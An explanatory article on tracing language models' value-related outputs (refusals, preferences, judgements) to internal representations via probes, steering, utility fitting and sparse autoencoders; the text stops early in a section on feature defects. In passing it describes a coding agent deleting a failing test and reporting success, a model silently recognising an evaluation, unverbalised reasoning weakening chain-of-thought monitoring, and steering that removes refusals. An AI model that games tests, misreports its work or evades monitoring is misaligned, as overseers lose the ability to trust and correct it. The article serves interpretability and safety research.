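# Tracing a neural network's value-related outputs to its internal representations

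## What it means to explain an output by an internal representation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes to produce an output. A language model's developers choose its architecture, training data and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer a question. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the result an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

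The gap matters for value-related behaviour, meaning outputs that express or depend on a standard of what is good, bad, permitted or preferred. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, make the moral judgement that reading a partner's messages in secret is wrong, or choose to debug a program rather than write a poem. A coding agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might delete a failing test and then report that all tests passed, which looks like deception. But calling the report deceptive implies that the model had the true result available internally and wrote something else. An agent that reports a pass because it misread the log has made an error.

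Explaining a value-related output by an internal representation means identifying a pattern in the model's computation that stands for something, such as the harmfulness of a request, and showing that the output came from that pattern. The evidence needed to show this depends on how these models compute.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. Everything else it appears to do comes from repeating that step.

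A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position.

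Each layer makes two additions to the stream, one from its attention block and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) splits the work of a head into two parts: where to attend and what information to bring over. The head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from that position and every earlier one, multiplies the query with each key to get relevance scores, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. For example, at the last token of a request, a head can bring forward information from the word "explosive" fifteen tokens earlier. The MLP block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the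 incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. Researchers often describe the block as a memory in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the stored content.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Write e for the token's initial vector, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention and MLP blocks of layer k add. The final vector of a model with n layers is

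h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

and the logit of token t is the dot product uₜ · h, where uₜ is the unembedding vector for t. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the logit splits into one term per block, and a researcher can ask how much a given block contributed to the word "Sorry". The bookkeeping is slightly idealised. A normalisation step rescales the vector along the way, which Barez and colleagues treat as a constant factor for any fixed input. And a small term does not make a block unimportant, since later blocks compute their additions from what earlier blocks left in the stream.

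Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the probability of each token. Suppose a reply could start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure". If "I" has a logit of 14 and "Sure" has 12, then "I" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a refusal of forty tokens takes forty runs. Later positions attend to the activations at earlier positions, not just the words, so information can pass from one step to the next without appearing in the text.

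Training sets all the numbers in these matrices. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This model will readily continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more probable. Refusals and the assistant's manner come largely from post-training. But the base model already had to predict text about crimes, insults, promises and lies, so the representations behind a refusal may well have formed before post-training.

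### Concepts as directions

A single neuron sometimes represents a concept, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to people. Researchers therefore mostly look for concepts as directions in activation space.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a vector φ. The projection φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a positive or negative multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such vectors, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that vary by input. In the weaker form, at least some concepts correspond to vectors in this way. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law,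 because other studies have found features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces.

A network can also represent more concepts as directions than as individual neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, since two directions drawn at random have a cosine of roughly 1/√4096, or 0.016. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. The concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few are active at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since many concept directions would have a component along each neuron's axis. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though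 there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both build on this picture. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from an activation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use both to find what are usually called features. Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that predict a concept and also causally affect the behaviour connected with it. More commonly, any unit that responds to one describable thing is called a feature, whether or not it affects anything.

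### Present, used, explanatory

Someone who writes that a model refused "because it represented the request as harmful" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that an observer could use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to produce the output, so changing only the representation would change the answer. The strongest is that the representation causes refusals across situations, including other languages and phrasings, so someone who knew about it could predict where the model will fail to refuse.

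A network can represent information without using it to produce a particular output. Imagine a chatbot that answers chemistry questions. Its developers collect a thousand requests, half of them dangerous, and train a probe on activations from the middle of the network. The probe classifies 95% of the requests correctly, and the chatbot refuses nearly all the dangerous ones. These results don't show that the chatbot refuses because it represents the requests as dangerous. Suppose the refusals come from one attention head that carries forward a handful of words such as "bomb" and "poison". Erasing the direction the probe found would then leave the refusals unchanged, while blocking the head would stop them. The chatbot would also refuse a dog owner who asks which garden plants are poison to dogs, despite a low danger reading from the probe, and help someone who asks for a nerve agent by its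 systematic chemical name, despite a high reading. The danger information may be there because it helps the model predict something else, such as the tone of the conversation.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes networks in which a probe could decode information that was not needed where it was found. The networks were small transformers, with two layers of one attention head each, trained on strings of nested brackets, a task for which it is known exactly what information a solution needs. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the activations (its readings correlated with the true depth at about 0.67), yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link between a closing bracket and its matching opening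 bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance do help determine where the attention link goes, so the removal result shows only that depth was not needed at the place where it was removed.

The result is less tidy for a value-related property in a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements incorrectly, and took a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They broke the activations into 16,384 dictionary features and ranked these twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top hundred features in each ranking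 shared only twelve. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The removals also did not make the model honest. In one batch of 800 statements, they changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" four times, regardless of the facts.

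Models differ in how strongly the directions a probe finds also control their outputs. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe-like method could recover which broader concept a word belongs under from all four models in the study. The same directions also controlled word predictions fairly well in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. Activations can also affect an output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping activations in the middle layers changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A probe's failure to find information in a set of activations is therefore poor evidence that those activations don't affect the output.

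Showing that a network uses a representation on one set of prompts does not fully explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several representations of refusal in the same network, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. Most methods for tracing a computation also deal with the choice of a single token, whereas a deception may extend over pages. Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards narrower practical problems.

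### Why the model's own account is not enough

Asking a model why it refused a request is much easier than tracing the refusal to its internal representations, but nothing guarantees that the computation behind the refusal also shapes the explanation. The explanation is another output, generated token by token, and post-training favours explanations that raters find convincing. The experiments that Barez and colleagues review have mixed results. Models sometimes report a concept that experimenters have injected into their activations, even without training for the task. But Song and colleagues found that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, no better than they predict that of other models. This suggests that they are reasoning about language models in general, with no special access to their own state.

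Written reasoning is a more promising source of explanation, because many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the answer can draw on those steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile.

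A model can take a reasoning step without writing it down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network used an internal representation of Texas to reach "Austin" before it wrote a word. In a value-related case, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into ordinary sentences before the model's release, and found evidence that it had recognised a test as a test without mentioning it. Someone who read only the transcript could have wrongly concluded from the model's good behaviour in the test that it behaves well in general.

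As models become more capable, more of their computation goes unverbalised, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its work towards present-day safety. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor by its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that investigations of real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, often depend on working out what was happening inside the model when it acted.

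However, access to a model's activations is not always more informative than a careful reading of the text. Barez and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents predicted how a model would have behaved under changed circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcript.

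## Deciding exactly which output is to be explained

"This model cares about animals" is too vague to trace. It could mean that the model picks an animal shelter over a theatre when asked to choose, that it raises animal welfare unprompted when planning a menu, or that it writes a better grant proposal when an animal shelter will benefit. A model may do one of these things and not the others, and different computations may produce them. Researchers therefore choose a set of prompts and a number to compute from the model's outputs before they look inside the network. The number is usually the difference between two answers' logits, the rate of a behaviour over many runs, or a utility fitted to many pairwise choices.

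### The logit difference between two answers

Suppose a prompt describes a bequest that can go to an animal shelter (A) or a theatre (B), and asks for one letter. The logit difference, which is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", is the natural logarithm of the odds of "A" against "B". A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model picks the shelter in 73% of the cases where it gives either letter.

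The logit difference suits tracing because, like a single logit, it splits into one term per block, and a block that raises both letters equally cancels out. It also registers a partial effect that leaves the top answer unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics but trust this one most where they disagree. (Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another to see how the output changes.)

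Probabilities can hide large effects. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises an answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22, though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. The choice of metric can also change which part of a network looks important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and the last token of the subject's name stood out much more under probability than under logit difference.

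One weakness of the logit difference is that it rises whether one answer gains or the other loses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that simply damages the model pulls all the answers towards equal odds, which can look like a specific effect, so it is worth checking each logit separately. The metric also covers only one token, but a refusal can start with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "I", and "I" also starts "I'd be happy to help". If a model reasons in writing first, it may choose its answer hundreds of tokens before it gives the letter, and the final logit difference may then mostly reflect the model copying its own conclusion.

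### The rate of a behaviour over many runs

For behaviour that spans a long transcript, such as an agent cheating on a task, researchers run the model many times, classify each transcript and count the cases. If the behaviour appears in a fraction p of n runs, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula misleadingly gives zero when no cases appear. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 180 runs and a true rate of 1.7%, that chance is about 5%. Finding no cases in 180 runs is therefore still compatible with a rate near 1.7%, which would mean 17,000 cases in a million conversations.

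*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a refusal rate that depended heavily on the set-up. The study tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on a classic psychology experiment about favouritism between arbitrary groups. In one version, the model refused in 23.8% of 160 runs when it had no assigned persona, but in only 2.5% and 1.9% under an agreeable and a disagreeable persona. The margins of error were 2 to 7 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The classifier was a bigger hazard than chance, because it first counted refusals as unreadable answers when it searched for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

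A rate, such as how often a model cheats, is close to what people worry about, but it is hard to trace because each run involves thousands of tokens. One solution is to find a token where runs that cheat diverge from runs that don't, trace the logit difference there, and then check that an intervention changes the rate. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous metrics for exploring a network, and see a place for all-or-nothing metrics, such as accuracy, in confirming a result.

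### A utility scale fitted to pairwise choices

Neither number directly gives a ranking of many things. Asking the model for one often fails, because post-training encourages hedged answers to open questions about values. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for making models choose between two options at a time. Researchers then look for one number per option, its utility, that best reproduces the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

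P(i over j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A utility gap is thus the log odds of a choice, on the same scale as a logit difference. Thurstonian models, the other common kind, use a normal curve in place of σ. Many studies convert utilities to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174.

A model might be asked to choose between rescuing ten dogs, rescuing ten hens and repairing a museum roof, two options at a time, with 100 trials per pair. If it picks the dogs over the hens 76 times and the hens over the roof 76 times, each gap is 200 Elo points, or 1.15 units of utility. With the roof set at 0, the hens are at 200 and the dogs at 400. The fitted scale then predicts that the model will pick the dogs over the roof, a comparison not yet measured, 91% of the time. If it does so in only 55 of 100 trials, a single scale doesn't describe its choices.

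Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so setting the roof's rating to 0 was arbitrary. The same ratings would fit a model that favors all three outcomes and one that would avoid them all. The LessWrong post *do llms have stable preferences* addresses this by including an opt-out option rated 0, as Anthropic did in its Claude 4 system card.

### Order, wording and persona

Choices also depend on things unrelated to the options themselves, such as the order in which they appear. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and invented cities. They presented each of 200 pairs in both orders under 50 paraphrases of one question, for 20,000 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name it saw first 82% of the time, compared with 52% for Gemini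 2.5 Flash. With cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time.

Presenting both orders is necessary, but averaging the two choice rates understates the preference. Suppose the dogs' utility exceeds the hens' by 1.15 units and the model adds 2 units to whichever option comes first. It then picks the dogs 96% of the time when they come first and 30% when they come second. The average is 63%, but a utility gap of 1.15 alone would give 76%. Averaging the log odds, 3.15 and −0.85, recovers 1.15. Fitting a separate position term α makes the same correction across a whole dataset. The probability of choosing i when it comes first is then σ(uᵢ − uⱼ + α).

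Wording can determine whether a model shows a preference. When Blumer and colleagues asked which of two names the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. That is an understandable reading of the question, but many other paraphrases shifted the results for no obvious reason. The remedy is to use many wordings and report how much the results vary, since a preference that appears under only a few of them may reflect the question more than the options.

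The answer options also matter, because a forced choice turns indifference into an apparent ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model.

An assigned persona can change how a model ranks its options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks and also looked for a direction inside the network that tracks preferences. When a prompt made the model play an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant. Each persona therefore needs its own scale, because one fitted to their pooled choices would describe neither.

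### Whether fitted preferences act as incentives

Even a scale that survives these controls describes only choices between written options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect anything else. They had seven models choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting policies. They showed each pair in both orders, held back 5% of the pairs, and fitted a Thurstonian scale to the rest for each model and domain. The 28 scales predicted the held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of those choices were easy to predict, since the models nearly always preferred saving 1,000 people to saving one, but accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, where there were no numbers to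 compare.

Some of the rankings would be alarming if they were the models' goals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the study, reports that models gave people from sub-Saharan Africa a far higher value than people from Western Europe.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the promise. Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. It did not reliably win more than half in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

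The null result is informative because the judges could detect effort and the models didn't always write equally well. Adding a plea to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful lowered it to 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor, so the models did respond to some consequences. The null result also held when the utility gaps were larger and when the models could reason before writing. However, over half of the main comparisons ended in ties, and the study left out the most capable models of the time.

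Other work has found some effects on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman note that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences predicted donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models kept working on a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. The safest reading of Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore that preferences fitted to choices don't automatically affect writing quality.

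### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices a consequence by having twenty models from ten providers pick one of two tasks and then start on it. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetising 20 words or 40. In another, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, most of them from Quora. In the last, it made 720 choices between workplace tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scales with a term for the order of the options, which turned out to be essential. For Llama 3.3 70B on workplace tasks, being listed first was worth 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first task.

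Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of the same output length, and the gap was larger in more capable models. Nearly all models ranked one group of questions highest. The researchers call this group "leisure" because they derived the questions from essays that models wrote when free to write anything. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by about 310 Elo points.

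These findings show what models choose when they then have to do the work they chose, but the reasons for their choices are less certain. Language models wrote the leisure questions and labelled the features, and a labelled feature may only be correlated with whatever drives the choice. The results do not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because Wang and colleagues measured which task a model takes on, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured how well it does a task it is assigned.

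### What the gap means for finding a representation

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that predicts its utilities for saving different animals. That direction may well help produce the model's choices, but Zhou and Ackerman's results give little reason to expect it to affect an essay. The model might compute the ranking only when prompted for a comparison, so there would be no ranking to find while it writes the essay. Or it might represent the outcome's value throughout the essay without using it, as in the small bracket-matching networks where a probe could read a nesting depth that the network didn't need there. Measuring activity along the direction while the model writes would help distinguish these cases. Behaviour alone can't distinguish them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that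 methods like theirs describe observable behaviour and not the mechanisms behind it.

A gap between a model's stated values and its choices can also come from how they are measured. Mahajan and colleagues compared how models ranked values in the abstract with what they chose in 3,000 described dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice, and about 0.7 when only the abstract test allowed neutral answers. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Someone who saw only the 0.2 figure might look for two separate representations to explain a gap that largely disappears when the answer options change. Other gaps appear when the situation itself changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave much more weight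 to a partner's payoff and to the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games.

Even within one test, a model's choices may not follow a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose between every pair of 50 items, controlling for order, wording and labels. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A single scale with random noise cannot produce that pattern. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, although one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in these dilemmas. The extra rankings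 need not represent competing values, since some models' comparisons of city populations also required several. No one has matched these rankings to activations. If they do correspond to something in the network, a probe trained on the average ranking would target a quantity that the model never computes.

The output to be explained should therefore depend on the concern. If the concern is that a model will do worse work for some people than for others, the output to trace is a measure of the quality of that work. A direction found from forced choices is a reasonable candidate, but it explains the problem only if changing the direction also changes the quality of the work.

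## Finding candidate representations of a value or trait

After choosing an output to explain, a researcher looks for representations inside the network that may have contributed to it. The method depends on whether the researcher can name the concept in advance. A researcher who suspects that a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful can collect harmful and harmless requests and look for a direction in the model's activations that separates them. But if an agent deleted a failing test, the researcher may not know whether to look for deception, haste, a role the model was playing or a misread instruction. In that case, the researcher needs a list of the sparse autoencoder features or neurons that were active at the time.

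Searching for a concept chosen in advance takes less work than searching without one, and it usually gives a more accurate detector. But a search for harmfulness can only find representations that resemble harmfulness, so it can't reveal a cause nobody thought of.

### Directions from contrasting texts

To find a named concept, researchers gather texts that show it and texts that don't, run the model on all of them, and record the activation at one layer and one position in each. The simplest candidate is the difference of means,

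d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation over the texts that show the trait and μ₋ the average over the others. The score of a new activation h is the dot product d · h, and a natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two means.

A linear probe, in its most common form, is a logistic regression. It has one weight per number in the activation, plus an offset b, and estimates

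P(trait given h) = σ(w · h + b)

with the same S-shaped function σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if text i shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the probe's estimate for that text. The last term discourages large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred texts could fit accidents of the sample. The weight vector w is the candidate direction.

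The two methods can disagree even on a tiny dataset. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and two deceptive replies give (3, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 1), while two honest ones give (1, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The means are (3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so d = (2, 2, 0). The deceptive replies score 16 and 8, and the honest ones score 8 and 0. The cut-off is also 8, so one reply of each kind falls exactly on it. A probe with weights (4, 0, 0) and an offset of −8 separates the two kinds, giving both deceptive replies a 98% probability of being deceptive and both honest ones 2%.

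The second number might track how formal the writing is. It varies a lot within each group and happens to be higher on average among the deceptive replies. The difference of means includes all of that chance gap, while a probe can give less weight to a number that doesn't reliably distinguish the groups. Adding d to the model's activations to make it more deceptive would also make it more formal.

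However, a better detector is not always a better candidate for the cause, since a probe may rely on information that the model never uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that difference-of-means directions for true and false statements generalised as well as those from other probing methods and had more influence on the model's outputs. The probe's direction and the difference-of-means direction both take little compute, so it makes sense to find both and check the angle between them. In the example their cosine is 0.71, which is low enough to justify checking what the second number contributes.

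### Which layer and which token

Researchers usually fit a separate direction at each layer and compare the directions on held-out texts. The early layers mostly represent the words themselves and their immediate context, and the last few increasingly represent the upcoming token. A direction from the last layers that separates refused requests from answered ones may therefore represent little more than that the next word is "Sorry". As a rule of thumb, abstract properties are easiest to read in the middle layers, but the model may use a property at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read.

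The right token position depends on the output. For refusals, a sensible choice is the end of the prompt, including the markers that the chat format adds after the user's message, because the model has then processed the whole request but not begun to answer. At later positions, the direction could simply reflect the words "I can't" that the model has already written. For a choice between A and B, the right position is the token just before the letter. For a trait that affects a whole reply, such as flattery, the right choice is an average over all the reply's tokens, although averaging can obscure something brief, like a single false sentence in a long report.

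Forty layers and five positions give 200 candidate directions. If a researcher picks the one that scores best on the held-out texts, that score will overstate its accuracy, because some of the 200 will do well by luck. The researcher should instead report its accuracy on a third set of texts that played no part in the choice.

### Confounds and control tasks

A probe learns whatever difference between the two sets of texts best predicts the labels. If the harmful requests come from a list of crimes and the harmless ones from a cookery forum, the probe may detect crime vocabulary, sentence length or punctuation rather than harmfulness. It could still score 99% on held-out requests from the same two sources. A probe for a value may also detect mentions of the value in texts that don't express it. For example, "Honesty is for people with nothing to hide" mentions honesty but doesn't endorse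 it.

Leaving a whole topic out of the fitting data helps expose such problems. A direction fitted to requests about weapons and drugs should also work on requests about stalking. A stricter check uses texts that have either the trait or the confound but not both, such as a courteous threat, a rude message that offers real help, or a crime novelist's question about how detectives identify poisons.

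A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels correspond to no property of language, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

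For a moral concept, one could toss a coin for each of 200 scenarios, give every paraphrase of a scenario the same coin-toss label, and split its paraphrases between the training and test sets. If a probe for cruelty scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the coin-toss labels, it may be recognising scenarios. If it scores 55% on the coin-toss labels, memorisation can't explain the 95%. This control task doesn't protect against confounds, and the crime-and-cookery detector would pass it easily. A clean result on held-out texts isn't conclusive either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

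It is better to deal with confounds when writing the texts. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten basic values with a method called ConVA. The positive and negative texts for a value share a context but differ in the value they express. A linear classifier fitted to the model's activations on these texts provides the value's vector. For security, one might write two accounts of the same person weighing the same two job offers. In one she takes the permanent post because she wants to know where she will be in five years, and in the other she takes the short contract because she doesn't want to know. Job-hunting, salaries and the narrator's style are common to both accounts, so the classifier can't use them to tell the accounts apart.

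Even when the context is controlled, the paired texts still differ in whatever always accompanies the value. Texts that favour security will contain more words like "steady" and "safe" than texts that reject it, and a vector for those words would separate the pairs just as well. Jin and colleagues' main evidence comes from steering, or adding the vector to the activations to change the output. They report that their method had the highest success rate of those they compared, across all ten values. This suggests the vectors can control the output, but a vector that only made the model talk about safety might be mistaken for one that made it value safety.

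### Recursive feature machines

A weighted sum of the activations may be too simple to capture how a concept relates to them. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published a method for such cases in *Science* in February 2026. It uses a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that alternates between predicting the label and finding which directions the prediction depends on.

It starts with a predictor f that labels an activation by its similarity to labelled examples. Next, it computes the gradient of f at each example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. It combines these gradients into a matrix,

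M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

whose leading eigenvector is the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall. Then it fits f again, this time measuring similarity with M, so that differences along important directions count for more and differences along unimportant ones for less. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvector serves as the concept's direction. With the invented activations above, the formality number would gradually stop counting towards similarity, because the predictions hardly depend on it.

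The method needs fewer than 500 labelled examples per concept. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the team used 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that weren't to find the "conspiracy theorist" representation. The team searched for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, preferred places and personas. Strengthening the "conspiracy theorist" direction made a model explain the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. Strengthening an "anti-refusal" direction made a model give instructions for robbing a bank.

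A difference of means also works with a few hundred texts, so such small samples are less of an advantage over simpler methods than they may seem. Prompts about conspiracies also differ from other prompts in topic, not only in the kind of person who would write them, and an algorithm that finds the most predictive direction will find topic if topic predicts best. The change in the model's manner is some evidence that the direction captured more than topic.

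### Sparse autoencoders

When nobody can name the concept, there are no labels to fit. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on millions of the model's activations to copy each one through a bottleneck:

z = ReLU(E h + a), ĥ = D z + b

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, and a and b are offsets. Each column of D is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space with its length fixed at 1, and z says how much of each entry the copy ĥ contains. The dictionary is much larger than the activation, often with tens of thousands of entries or more. Training minimises

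L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries in z to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries. The approach builds on decades of research on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues report that it reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. A related network, the transcoder, learns to imitate what an MLP block computes instead of copying an activation.

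The dictionary's features have no names, so researchers have to label them. They run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where a feature is most active, and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. They can test the description by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. But the strongest activations are a small part of a feature's activity, so a label such as "insincere apologies" may fit the top twenty passages but not the next thousand. To find candidates for a value, a researcher can search the labels for related words or, to rely less on the labels, look for features that are more active in transcripts with the related behaviour than in closely matched ones without it.

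### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some dictionary entries, called dead features, are never active on any text. They waste capacity, but developers have found ways to revive many of them during training. The more serious defects occur in features that appear to work normally.

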